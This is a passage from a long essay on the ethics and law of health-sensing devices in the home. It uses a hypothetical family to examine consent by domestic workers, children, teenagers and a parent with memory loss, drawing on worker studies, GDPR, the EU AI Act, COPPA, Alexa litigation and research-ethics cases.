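Few workers confronted their employers, and more than half of the Chinese workers treated monitoring as an inevitable part of the job. Workers in all three countries tried to stay out of view, at least for private moments. A British nanny turned her back to the camera whenever she texted. Some workers in China took calls on the balcony or spoke in dialect so that the family couldn't follow.

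Some American nannies had left jobs or turned them down. One quit because the parents constantly checked the cameras and texted her corrections, and another declined an offer because the mother hadn't been open about the cameras. Most said they would quit if they found a hidden camera.

Asking sometimes worked. The British carer got a camera moved from the bedroom to the living room, and one Chinese employer turned off the bedroom camera when the baby wasn't there. Two American families told the same nanny that they would take their cameras down if she minded, though they preferred to keep them, and she let them stay. Her agreement is stronger evidence of consent than most because both families had given her a real choice, but she may still have wondered how they would react if she asked them to remove the cameras.

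Other workers had reason to be cautious. One American nanny's employers said they had dismissed her because footage showed her on her phone for about ten minutes while the child played. She believed the real reason was her religion and the footage was an excuse.

Interviews like these show how the pressure works but not how common it is. The workers with the most to fear may be the least likely to talk to a researcher. None of these studies included interviews with both a worker and her own employer about the same camera.

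Two other findings suggest that monitoring isn't every worker's main complaint, and that cameras may do the most harm in jobs that are already bad. Abu-Salma and colleagues cite a British study in which most migrant domestic workers had bigger privacy worries than their employers' smart devices, although those who had suffered abusive employers were more concerned about the devices. They also cite an analysis of job satisfaction among domestic workers in China, in which cameras had no direct effect but experiencing discrimination did.

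None of the four papers reports asking workers about a system that looks for illness, so their likely reaction has to be inferred from how they felt about cameras and crying detectors.

### The employer's case

A toddler can't tell Ana what happened while she was at work. Ana's mother might forget an incident, or describe it and not be believed. Other adults at a nursery would probably notice if a carer was rough, but in Ana's home the only other adult present may be her mother.

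One of the nannies made the parents' case herself when she said that nobody would be there to stop her if she chose to abuse a child, and that in this sense she had all the power. So although Ana has power over the nanny, the nanny has power over the toddler, who can't leave.

Cameras can also protect the worker. Some nannies preferred to work with them because footage could show that a bruise came from a fall. The protection is limited, though. A Chinese agency employee described a family who blamed their nanny when the baby hurt its nose. The video showed that she had done nothing wrong, but the employee said a client can still end the contract at any time.

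The evidence that monitoring detects or deters abuse is weak. In a survey that Abu-Salma and colleagues cite, many care home administrators believed that cameras in residents' rooms would do both, while a smaller but sizeable group expected them to damage morale and trust. The survey recorded administrators' opinions and did not count incidents. Several of the 16 parents thought cameras might improve a nanny's behaviour, but most hadn't noticed much difference, and none mentioned dismissing anyone over footage.

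Workers disagreed about how monitoring affected their conduct. Most of those in China thought it improved their work, though some said the stress made their work worse. Filipino domestic workers in an earlier Hong Kong study felt they gave poorer care when someone was watching. Some American nannies found it harder to be silly with the children.

A camera can record an assault that happens in front of it, but it is much less clear how often that happens, or whether someone who would hurt a child does it in another room instead. Without a measured reduction in abuse, Ana can defend a camera as a reasonable precaution but can't claim that it will keep the toddler safe.

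Ana has a weaker case for software that classifies handling as rough. Suppose the nanny works 150 days a year, never hurts the toddler, and is wrongly flagged by the software on 1% of days (an assumed figure). She would face one or two false accusations in an average year, with about a 78% chance of at least one. Ana could check each clip, but by then she would be watching for signs of guilt. The software might still be worth having if it reliably caught real abuse, but nobody has shown that it does.

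### Consent at work in European guidance

In its 2020 guidelines on consent under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board says workers are unlikely to be able to refuse an employer's request, such as one for camera monitoring, without fearing or risking some harm. It concludes that consent should not be the legal ground for most uses of workers' data.

The guidelines allow an exception where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In their example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until the filming ends. In Ana's home, this would mean switching off the screening whenever the nanny works, unless she says she would like it on, with no change to her hours or pay.

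Without consent, an employer might still justify ordinary footage by a legitimate interest in the toddler's safety. That isn't enough for health data, and apart from explicit consent, no exception in Article 9 of the GDPR obviously covers a kitchen sensor that detects the nanny's cough. If she isn't free to refuse, a vendor subject to the GDPR has no clear way to detect it lawfully.

European law probably restricts health findings about the nanny more effectively by regulating the vendor than by regulating Ana, since it is doubtful whether the household exemption covers Ana as an employer.

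### The EU ban on emotion recognition at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements. A system that listened to the nanny's voice and told Ana that the nanny was angry would be making this kind of inference.

The ban doesn't cover most of what a health screening system might find out about a nanny. The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the ban covers inferring that she is irritable, but not that she is exhausted, has a cough or is pregnant. A vendor could relabel a stress feature as a tiredness feature and sell much the same thing, though a regulator might not accept the new label.

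It is also unclear whether the ban reaches a private home. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" as anywhere people carry out tasks their employer has given them, which includes Ana's kitchen while the nanny is working there. But the Act exempts individuals from users' obligations when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. Ana could argue that looking after her own child is purely personal, and the nanny could answer that employing someone is not. The nanny's reading seems better, because caring for the toddler is her job, even if it is a family matter for Ana.

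Even if Ana won that argument, the vendor might still lose, because the ban also applies to putting such a system on the market and the exemption for personal use doesn't protect companies. A firm that advertised a camera for tracking a nanny's moods would take a considerable legal risk, though it would be harder to catch if it advertised a mood tracker for the family and left Ana to point it at the nanny. In either case, the firm might also invoke the safety exception, arguing that an angry carer is dangerous, but a mood score is poor evidence that anyone has been hurt.

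### International labour standards and Hong Kong's guidance

The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a convention on domestic workers in 2011. Article 6, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2012), requires countries to ensure that live-in workers have decent living conditions that respect their privacy. Article 7 requires countries to ensure that workers can find out their terms of employment. A camera over a worker's bed is hard to reconcile with Article 6, as is a contract that describes cameras only as "security systems" with Article 7.

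Recommendation 201, which the ILO published with the convention in *Decent Work for Domestic Workers* (2011), addresses health screening more directly. It advises countries to ensure that no domestic worker has to take an HIV or pregnancy test or disclose the result. It was written with clinics in mind, but a sensor that infers a pregnancy bypasses this protection without the worker having to do anything.

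Neither document gives the nanny much to use against Ana directly. The recommendation isn't binding, and the convention binds only countries that ratify it. The UK, the United States and China haven't. Enforcement is also difficult because inspectors can't enter a family's home freely. Under the *Domestic Workers Convention, 2011 (No. 189)*, countries are to specify when inspectors may enter a household, "having due respect for privacy", so protecting the family's privacy can make it harder to protect the worker's.

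Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), has addressed the question more directly. PCPD's *Can employers install CCTV at home to monitor domestic helpers?* explains that filming a helper's work counts as collecting her personal data, so the employer must follow the territory's privacy ordinance even at home. According to a PCPD case note, the employer must tell the helper what the recordings are for and what kinds of people may receive them. The regulator considers indiscriminate filming inherently intrusive.

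According to CLIC's *Can I install a video camera at home*, a summary by a Hong Kong legal information service, employers must first consider whether they need video and whether something else would do. If the helper complains, they may have to prove what evidence or suspicion led them to film her. This puts the burden on the employer, who has more power, and the helper's signed consent wouldn't remove it.

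Ana has no such suspicion. She only wants to know how the nanny treats the toddler, so she would have trouble justifying a camera under this guidance. A critic could fairly object that suspicion is a poor test when the possible victim can't talk, because the first sign of abuse may be an injury. The guidance also depends on complaints, and many of Hong Kong's helpers have good reason not to complain because they are migrants who must live in their employers' homes.

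### Comparing the remedies

The remedy workers asked for most often was to be told about cameras before being hired. Bernd and colleagues suggest a guide for the conversation, covering where the cameras are, whether they record sound, how long recordings last, how often the parents look and whether they use the footage to supervise. An employer with a screening system should also explain what the system can infer. This information helps a worker with other offers choose between them, but a worker who needs this job still has to accept the monitoring, even if she understands it better.

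A ban on health findings about workers protects them even if they don't object, and the employer gives up little. If Ana, who employs a nanny, worries about the toddler catching flu, paid sick leave would probably help more than counting the nanny's coughs, because the nanny could stay at home without losing pay. A system may have to recognise the nanny in order to leave her out, but Ana can avoid this by setting a timer to switch it off on the days the nanny works. The ban doesn't settle what Ana should do if the system detects something about the nanny's health anyway.

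If workers have access to footage, both sides can use it in a dispute. Several American nannies also wanted to use the nursery camera as a baby monitor. Parents who hadn't offered this mostly didn't object, but didn't think it would be useful. Neither group thought nannies should be able to edit or delete recordings. A sensible compromise is for Ana to give the nanny a copy of any footage she intends to hold against her, and to delete the rest after a few days. This wouldn't have protected the nanny in the Chinese case from dismissal, since the video already cleared her, unless the law also limited the reasons for dismissing her.

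Laws and collective agreements can set limits that a frightened worker can't set alone. Since 2020, Italy's national collective agreement for domestic work has required employers to give written notice before installing audiovisual equipment. It also forbids such equipment in the worker's own accommodation and in bathrooms. The clause is about recording, so it might not cover a radar unit or a mattress pad. A rule about findings would apply whatever sensor produced them.

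Agencies could write similar terms into every placement. One in China already forbids clients from putting cameras in workers' bedrooms. But clients pay the agencies, and an employee of another agency opposed training workers about privacy because they might then ask for higher wages or better protection, which would make more work for the agency.

Many of the American parents thought a law against cameras in their own homes would be unacceptable, and one argued that a nanny who dislikes them can work for someone else. That is a reasonable objection to banning every camera, but a poor reason to allow inferences about pregnancy, which no parent needs to keep a child safe. The strongest protections are therefore legal limits on what anyone may infer. Disclosure is still necessary, but it protects workers less than consent would if they and their employers were equals.

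### The nanny and the cleaner

Ana's nanny already works for her, so it is too late to tell her about a camera before hiring her. Some nannies in the American study saw a camera that appeared partway through a job as a sign that the parents had stopped trusting them. Ana should therefore raise the idea with her nanny before buying a camera, and first try less intrusive checks, such as calling the nanny's previous employers or occasionally coming home early.

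If Ana still wants a camera, she can let the nanny refuse it and keep her on the same hours and pay. Or she can make the camera a condition of the job and give the nanny enough notice to look for another one. Making it a condition may be defensible when the child is a toddler who can't speak, but Ana should then say it's a condition and not ask for a signature, because that would make it look as if the nanny had freely agreed.

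The camera should cover the place where the toddler plays, but leave the nanny somewhere off camera to take a break or make a call, and it doesn't need sound. Ana could limit herself to viewing recordings after an injury or another specific worry, and she should switch off crying logs, mood scores and every health finding about the nanny. The 761 Americans surveyed rated work monitoring among the least acceptable uses of a device, so checking the feed all afternoon would remove much of the justification for having it.

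The cleaner doesn't look after anyone, so Ana has no comparable reason to watch her. The sensors are meant for the family, but a cleaner who comes one morning a week passes them about 50 times a year, which may be enough for software to track changes in how she walks. She may also clean a dozen other homes, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to study the sensors in each.

The cleaner's hours are fixed, so Ana can set the system to stop making health findings that morning without the cleaner having to ask. The fall alarm in the kitchen and hallway can stay on for Ana's mother, as long as it keeps no history. Ana should show the cleaner how to cancel the alarm, because kneeling to scrub the floor may well set it off.

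## Who decides for children and for adults who cannot decide

The nanny can understand the equipment, even if she isn't free to refuse it, but Ana's toddler cannot understand it and Ana's mother sometimes cannot. Before the system screens the toddler, Ana's mother or the 15-year-old, someone may have to give proxy consent, meaning agreement on another person's behalf.

Ana can agree to have her own breathing measured for any reason, even curiosity. A proxy has less freedom because their authority exists for the other person's benefit. Medicine and law usually require the proxy to act in that person's interests, respect any known wishes, and choose the least intrusive means that will work. For an adult with a lifetime of opinions, the proxy tries to choose what that adult would have chosen. A toddler has no such opinions, so Ana can go only by the toddler's interests.

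These limits are easy to overlook at home, where Ana would be the proxy and would also buy the monitor and receive its alerts. In a hospital, the relative who signs for a patient rarely bought the monitor and doesn't usually receive its alerts.

### A toddler's alarm

Suppose Ana wants an alarm that sounds if the toddler falls out of bed or stops breathing. The toddler has an interest in not being hurt, and parents already watch toddlers most of the time, so the alarm adds little intrusion. Almost everyone would accept Ana's permission as enough.

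A parent's permission doesn't make a home monitor's alarm useful. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to rely on home heart and breathing monitors to prevent sudden infant death, because there is no good evidence that they work. An alarm that wakes a healthy child twice a week without cause isn't in the child's interests.

The case is harder if the system keeps a record. A vendor might store years of the toddler's speech and use it to estimate the risk of a developmental disorder. That could lead to early help, but the estimate could still be on file when the child is 20 and wishes nobody had made it. Ana can agree to the alarm without agreeing to let the vendor store the speech.

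### What a 15-year-old can keep private

With older children, researchers and doctors seek the child's own agreement, called assent, in addition to the parent's permission. US federal rules on research with children define assent as affirmative agreement, not mere failure to object. An ethics board can waive assent if the study offers an important health benefit that the child can't get elsewhere. By that standard, Ana would need her 15-year-old to say yes before most kinds of screening.

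The parent-child exception in *Georgia v. Randolph* would deny the 15-year-old a veto over a police search, but health care law gives adolescents more control. In *Gillick* (1985), a case about contraception, Britain's House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. Every American state lets minors consent to some care for sexually transmitted infections. Many do the same for contraception, pregnancy care, counselling or drug treatment, often from a set age. When a minor lawfully consents alone, the federal health privacy rule generally defers to state law on whether the parent may see the records. Some states have become stricter. A 2024 Idaho law, for example, requires a parent's consent for most care.

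The main argument for confidentiality is that teenagers avoid care if they expect their parents to find out. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002), in *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*, surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Of these, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. The figure doesn't apply to teenagers in general, because these were clinic patients answering a hypothetical question, but even a much smaller effect would matter.

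None of these rules binds Ana, just as a parent who finds a pregnancy test in the bin hasn't broken any medical confidence. But a screening system could defeat the purpose of the rules, because a 15-year-old might come home from a confidential appointment to find that Ana had already received an alert. How much that matters depends on what the system finds.

Ana's case is strongest for self-harm. A doctor who thought a 15-year-old was in serious danger would usually involve a parent, and a few hours could matter. Ana would still need a specific reason to worry about this child, since a system that checks every teenager would produce many false alarms. The 15-year-old should be told about the monitoring, because discovering it later could end the conversations most likely to help. They should also be able to name another adult to receive the alert, in case the trouble is at home.

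The case for screening for drug use depends partly on whether anyone is in immediate danger. An alarm for a person who is unconscious and barely breathing is much like a fall alarm, and Ana could defend it on the same grounds. Software that infers cannabis use from sleep patterns is closer to a drug test. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents who suspect drug use to consult the teenager's doctor instead of testing at home. Consulting the doctor is less intrusive and more likely to lead to treatment.

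Ana's case is much weaker for pregnancy. A 15-year-old who thinks they might be pregnant can buy a cheap test and decide whom to tell. A system that inferred pregnancy from heart rate would take that decision away. It would also leave a record with the vendor, and in a place that restricts abortion, a court might order the vendor to hand it over.

Ana has no case for findings about sexual orientation, because it is not an illness, a danger or wrongdoing. If a parent reacts badly, the teenager could lose their home. The GDPR treats sexual orientation as sensitive data, and the CJEU held in 2022 that this protection also covers information that reveals it indirectly, such as a partner's name. A log of who stays over in the 15-year-old's room could also reveal it.

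### American law on children's data

The United States' federal privacy rule for children mainly protects them from companies. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* covers children under 13. It applies to commercial online services aimed at children, and to others whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. Before collecting data, operators must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent", for example through a signed form, a card payment or a video call. The rule counts passive tracking as collection.

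The toddler is young enough for this protection, but the 15-year-old isn't. Even the toddler might not get it if the vendor doesn't know that it has a child's data. The vendor knows if Ana creates a child profile, but it may not if she puts an adult's sleep pad under the toddler's mattress.

The Federal Trade Commission amended its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. It began enforcing them in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update* (2026). The rule's definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone, such as voiceprints, gait patterns and face templates. But the definition does not mention inferences, so it is unclear how far the rule covers a health score that software derives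 from a child's voice. Companies also need separate consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the service depends on the disclosure.

One exception makes a distinction like the one between answering Ana's mother and screening her. If the toddler asks a speaker for a song, the company may record the request without a parent's consent, as long as it uses the recording only to respond and then deletes it immediately. A company that kept the recording to look for delayed speech couldn't rely on this exception, which follows a similar Federal Trade Commission policy on voice commands.

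A service may also need to work out who is a child before it can protect children. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, the commission announced in February 2026 that it would limit enforcement against companies that collect children's data for age verification without asking a parent first, provided they otherwise comply with the rule. The policy doesn't let a vendor reuse a voice sample collected to check age for health screening.

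The rule gives children no privacy from their parents. A parent may review whatever the service has collected from the child, stop further collection and have the data deleted. Ana could therefore review recordings of her 12-year-old confiding in an assistant. This suits a toddler much better than a child approaching adolescence. At 13, the child also loses the rule's protection from the company. The GDPR, by contrast, lets children consent to online services themselves from 16, or from as young as 13 where a country has lowered the age. In some countries, a vendor that relied on consent could therefore ask Ana's 15-year-old directly.

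### The Alexa recordings case

In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of breaking the children's privacy rule with Alexa. It alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default since at least May 2018 and had sometimes failed to delete recordings and transcripts when users asked, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

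Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The court order, entered that July, requires it to delete a child's personal information at a parent's request. It must also delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children's Data* reported that Amazon denied violating the law. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

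At the time, the rule required companies to keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary. The amended rule also explicitly bans indefinite retention and requires a written policy that says when the data will be deleted. A vendor that wanted to track the toddler's sleep for years would have to explain why it needed the old data and state when it would delete it.

### Whether a parent's contract binds a child

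Neither the rule nor the settlement determines whether Ana's acceptance of the terms binds her children. *B.F. v. Amazon* came closer to deciding this. In 2019, parents sued on behalf of children whom Alexa had allegedly recorded without consent. The complaint covered eight states, according to MediaPost's *Amazon And Families End Privacy Battle Over 'Voiceprint' Collection*.

Amazon wanted private arbitration because the parents had accepted terms that required it. *Amazon Can't Force Arbitration of Minors' Privacy Claims Based on Alexa Recordings* explains that the parents had also separately consented to the collection of children's information, though the children had agreed to nothing. The families' lawyers replied that the contracts Amazon relied on didn't say parents were consenting for their children. They argued that Amazon could have added this "with a few keystrokes", according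 to MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Children's Privacy Claims Over Voiceprint Collection*.

In *B. F. v. Amazon.com Inc* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the families. It relied on a Washington case in which families had sued a builder over mould, pests and poisonous gases in their new homes. The parents' purchase contracts required arbitration, but Washington's Supreme Court let the children sue in court because the builder owed them a duty that did not come from the contracts. The appeals court reasoned that the recording statutes likewise protected the Alexa plaintiffs whatever their parents had signed.

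The decision is narrow because the court applied Washington law and did not publish the ruling as precedent. *Ninth Circuit Sends Alexa Surreptitious Recording Case to Arbitration* reports that the court also sent another Alexa case to arbitration, although the woman who brought it hadn't accepted the terms herself. The trial court in that case had applied California law.

*B.F.* was about where the children could sue, not whether a parent can consent to recording on a child's behalf. The families withdrew the case on undisclosed terms before anyone decided the consent question. A judge dismissed it without prejudice on 21 December 2021, which leaves the claims open to a new lawsuit (Mealey's, 2022). The March 2026 order in *Garner* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington doesn't settle the question either, because it deals with adults.

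Older telephone cases conflict on whether a parent may consent for a child. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a mother had taped her 14-year-old daughter's calls during a custody dispute. A federal appeals court held that a parent may consent for a child if she reasonably and honestly believes that recording is necessary for the child's best interests, but it left this mother's motives to be decided at trial. In *State v. Christensen* (2004), Washington's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for parents and excluded evidence from a mother who had used a cordless phone's base unit to listen to her 14-year-old daughter talking to a boyfriend.

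The limits in *Pollock* are much the same as those on proxy consent in medicine. Under its test, Ana could probably agree to recording the toddler if she had good reason to think someone was hurting the child. Wanting to know what her 15-year-old says to friends wouldn't be enough.

### Parents who disagree and children who visit

Suppose Ben is the toddler's father and doesn't want the toddler screened. The American rule on children's data requires consent only from "a parent", so a vendor can accept Ana's consent alone. In England, either parent with parental responsibility can usually act alone, and the other parent can ask a court to decide.

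US research rules are a better model. One parent's permission is enough if a study carries minimal risk or could directly benefit the child. If the risk is greater and the study would not directly benefit the child, both parents must generally agree. For Ana's home, this suggests that one parent could authorise a breathing alarm that deletes its data, but both would have to agree to a lasting profile of the toddler's speech. Ben could refuse the alarm only in the toddler's interests, for instance because it kept waking the child, and not because he dislikes sensors.

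Suppose the 15-year-old's parents are separated, and the teenager spends alternate weeks with a father across town. Ana's permission may cover the alarm in her hallway, but it gives her no good claim to a nightly report from his flat. If the system followed the teenager between homes, each parent could use it to monitor the other's household. A log of late nights could also become evidence in a custody dispute, and the teenager would have good reason to resent having supplied it.

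For a child under 13, the American children's online privacy rule (COPPA) gives a parent a right to review the child's data and requires the company to check only that the person asking is a parent. Read literally, it could let a father request recordings of his child made by a smart speaker in the mother's home. A vendor should at least remove other people's voices before handing over the recordings.

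When another family's child comes to play, Ana cannot consent to screening on the child's behalf. The parents have trusted her to keep the child safe, which covers calling an ambulance but not estimating how the child's speech is developing. She could text the parents beforehand for permission, but it is simpler to pause health findings for the afternoon, as for other guests. Pausing also works if the visitor is a classmate of the 15-year-old, since the classmate's own agreement would matter too.

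### When Ana's mother can decide

Early memory loss doesn't by itself take away someone's right to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice isn't proof that they lack it. To have capacity for a particular decision, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice.

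The test applies to one decision at a time. Ana's mother may be able to decide about a fall sensor but not about speech analysis on the same afternoon. For speech analysis, she would need to understand how software could compare her speech over two years, what the comparison might show and who would see the result.

Her ability to decide may also vary. If she is clearer in the mornings, Ana should ask then, show her the device, and ask again another day to see whether her answer is the same. Installing a sensor can usually wait a week. It would be wrong to pick a bad afternoon so that she is less likely to object.

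If Ana's mother can decide and refuses screening, Ana can't use proxy consent to overrule her. Ana can offer an alarm button or ask again later, but nagging her mother until she gives in would raise the same doubts as nagging Ben.

### Agreeing in advance

Because her memory loss is at an early stage, Ana's mother can probably still say what she would want later. A useful advance agreement would state what the sensors may detect, who may see the results, which rooms are off limits and what would make her want the system removed.

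In England, a valid advance refusal of medical treatment is binding. A fall sensor probably isn't treatment, so a person's written statement about one would carry weight but wouldn't be binding. Whoever later decides in that person's best interests must consider their past and present wishes, and whether something less restrictive would work.

Past and present wishes can conflict. Suppose a woman agrees to a sensor this year, but two years later she keeps pulling it off the wall because she thinks a stranger is watching her. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the choices people make while competent should govern their later care, because those choices express the life they wanted. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, has objected that following those earlier choices can sacrifice the person who exists now to the values of an earlier self.

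Dresser's objection seems stronger here. The earlier agreement is a good reason to install the sensor without asking again every week, but a device that frightens her every day is harming her now. Minnesota's rule for nursing home cameras similarly does not let a representative consent if the resident objects. Ana should look for another safeguard, such as an alarm only on the front door, before she considers putting the sensor back.

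A power of attorney lets someone choose in advance who will decide for them. England has one kind for property and finances and another for health and welfare. If Ana held only the first, she could pay her mother's bills but couldn't decide about health screening. A health and welfare attorney can act only when the person lacks capacity for the decision in question, so even that power wouldn't let Ana override her mother's refusal if her mother could still make the decision herself. In the United States, an attorney's authority depends on the state and the wording of the document.

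Without such a document, being a daughter gives Ana no general authority in England. However, the law protects people who provide care if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that they are acting in the person's best interests. Swiss law does give relatives a right to decide for a patient who lacks capacity.

### What an ethics study recommends

*Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) is an ethical analysis that mainly covers hospitals and nursing homes. It concludes that staff must deactivate a sensor if a competent patient withholds consent. If a patient can't decide, others should follow the patient's documented or presumed wishes, and relatives can provide evidence of those wishes. On this approach, Ana should report what her mother would want, even if Ana wants something different.

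They also recommend choosing the least intrusive sensor when several are equally effective, deleting data automatically after a set period, and regularly reviewing whether the patient still needs the device. They warn that relatives may want information out of curiosity, and that sensors can give relatives details the patient would have kept private.

Some of their other conclusions are less cautious. They want unobtrusive sensors to become a clinical standard for people with dementia, especially those at risk of falling, though they acknowledge there is little evidence of benefit. Partly because they see no significant harm, they also think it justifiable to assume that patients would want their data analysed and stored for the sake of their health.

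Ana can't infer her mother's wishes from what older people supposedly think. *Privacy Barriers in Health Monitoring* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 articles on attitudes to health monitoring and found contradictory results. In some studies, most participants had no privacy concerns, while in others privacy was a major reason to reject the technology. This may be partly because the participants differed, including in how much they knew, and because researchers framed the questions differently.

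Lahr and colleagues do not consider harm a problem in clinical practice, because hospitals and nursing homes presumably don't use the information against patients. A home has fewer safeguards. Ana has no colleague to question how she uses the data, and a disagreement with her mother could affect what she does with it.

### Home sensors in English social care

Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, studied what happens when families receive such data. They evaluated three English councils that had placed motion, door, bed and other sensors in homes, mostly those of older people, many with dementia. Between August 2024 and April 2025, they interviewed 51 staff and others involved in the services, 16 relatives or other unpaid carers, and three people who lived with the sensors.

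The researchers could not interview people who lacked the capacity to consent, so they learned about being monitored mostly from the people who did the monitoring. Care staff also chose whom to approach, so families who liked the service may be overrepresented. The study is therefore better evidence of how families use sensors than of how the monitored people feel about them.

Some people were able to refuse. An installer described people telling staff to take the equipment away, and services had to withdraw sensors that people found too intrusive. Staff also reported that sensors could worsen anxiety and paranoia, particularly among people using mental health services.

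Others knew little about the devices in their homes. One family told a relative with dementia that the sensors were "alarms for the property", because they thought the real explanation would confuse and frustrate her. Another carer had installed Ring cameras and said the woman being cared for "would be mortified if she knew". The family had told her about the cameras, but the carer doubted that she realised anyone could look in.

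Simplifying an explanation is reasonable when a resident can't follow a long one, but telling her that the sensors are property alarms conceals that they track her and that her family can see the results. "This tells us if you're up and about" would be just as short and would let her object to being tracked. If her family avoids a true explanation because they expect her to refuse, that expectation is evidence of her wishes.

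Access to the data differed between councils. In one, relatives monitored the data continuously through an app, although the supplier handled urgent alerts. In another, a team reviewed the data and called the family when something changed. The second arrangement could give Ana's mother more privacy from her daughter, but it would let strangers see her routines.

Attribution was also a problem. One council mostly used its sensors for people living alone, because they couldn't distinguish one person's movements from another's.

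### When reassurance stops serving the person

Relatives in the English study valued the reassurance. One, who checked every night that their mother was in her chair or bed, said, "I can breathe easy, until I look at the app again." This suggests that the relief can be short-lived, and Wherton and colleagues warn that access to data can increase carers' anxiety.

Sometimes the relative and the person being monitored have the same interest. One carer took graphs of her son's disturbed sleep to his specialist, who had him investigated for possible sleep apnoea. The data supported the son's earlier complaints of sleeping badly. Other carers used motion data to check whether paid care workers were staying long enough. This may have protected the person receiving care, but it also meant monitoring the workers, some of whom were uneasy about it.

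In another case, the two interests conflicted. A son saw from a sensor that his mother's front door had been open for three or four minutes, and he rang her. She said she wanted to see who was passing. He told her not to do it again because she didn't know who might be outside, then told the interviewer that she was lonely. His worry was understandable, but the sensor led him to discourage one of her few contacts with other people, when regular visits would have helped her more than keeping the door closed.

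Ana can test her own requests by asking what anyone would do for her mother with the information. After a fall alert, someone would help her up. A sudden increase in night-time bathroom visits might lead a doctor to check for an infection. A minute-by-minute record of which room her mother is in would mostly help Ana stop worrying.

Ana's peace of mind still matters. If worry exhausts her, her mother's care may suffer, and Lahr and colleagues cite research in which patients accepted a loss of privacy to ease the burden on their families. But that choice is her mother's to make, and Ana should ask while her mother can still answer. Ana may also need much less than a full record. A message each evening that nothing unusual has happened would give her most of the reassurance without revealing when her mother had friends round. Older people in the New York discussions wanted to keep that information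 from their families.

The same test counts against listening for further memory loss. Ana's mother already knows that her memory is failing, so a monthly score would mainly show Ana how quickly it is getting worse. If her mother also wants to know, she can agree to the listening. If she can no longer decide, a memory clinic can assess her when her care might need to change, without anyone analysing everything she says in the kitchen.

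## What to do with a finding about someone who never agreed

Suppose Ana's mother agrees to have her speech analysed, and a month later Ana's phone shows an alert that Ben, who also talks in the kitchen, has the speech pattern of early memory decline. Ana opted in, but Ben refused. Even if Ana's opt-in couldn't authorise a finding about him, she still has to decide what to do with the alert.

Medical researchers have long argued about whether one person's consent can cover another person, because they routinely ask volunteers about relatives who haven't agreed to take part.

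### The twin study in Virginia

In the summer of 1998, a man opened an envelope from Virginia Commonwealth University and found a questionnaire for his daughter, who was part of a long-running twin study. Some of the questions were about her parents and her twin, according to *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003). One reportedly asked whether her father suffered from depression (van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues, *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*, 2026). He complained that the rest of the family was taking part in research without consenting.

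The federal Office for Protection from Research Risks investigated and concluded that VCU's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, should have considered the risk to family members. On 11 January 2000 the office suspended all of the university's research on human subjects. It lifted the suspension on 31 January, according to VCU News' *OPRR approves VCU’s revised MPA* (2000), but an outside board had to re-review earlier studies before they could resume. By December about 1,100 studies had approval and about 100 were still waiting, according to VCU News' *OHRP lifts restrictions on human subjects research at VCU* (2000).

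VCU attributed the suspension to administrative deficiencies in its review board, and officials identified no participant who had been harmed. The officials faulted the board for not properly considering whether the father was a research subject, but they did not rule that everyone mentioned in a survey must consent.

The American Society of Human Genetics' *Family Medical History and Privacy Advisory Statement* (2000) told geneticists that no such general rule existed, although it reported that the federal office had agreed with the father about his privacy. It warned that asking every relative for consent could make family studies impossible. It also suggested that family history might not be strictly private, since relatives already know it, and that it is hearsay until someone checks the medical records. VCU News' *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001) reported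 that some researchers stopped collecting family data anyway until the question was settled.

The hearsay objection has some merit, because a daughter who grew up with a depressed father is entitled to describe her own childhood. But letting his family know something doesn't mean he agreed to have it in a university's files. Marianne Elliott, who had worked for the federal oversight office, thought he was angry mostly because nobody had asked him.

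### When a relative becomes a research subject

*Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001), a set of recommendations from the US National Institutes of Health, says that a relative becomes a human subject once a researcher obtains information about them that is both private and individually identifiable. The relative must then consent, unless a review board waives the requirement. The National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) agreed that merely being mentioned doesn't make a relative a subject. It told boards to consider how much information researchers collect about the relative, how sensitive it is, whether they can record it without revealing who the relative is, and how treating the relative as a subject would affect the original volunteer.

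NIH generally treated what volunteers say about their relatives as background to the volunteers' own lives, so it did not consider the information private. If researchers need to verify it, they should recruit the relative. This distinction works well in Ana's home. When she tells her doctor that Ben's snoring keeps her awake, she is describing her own life. A pad that counts his pauses in breathing checks her account of him, so by the same reasoning, using it requires his agreement.

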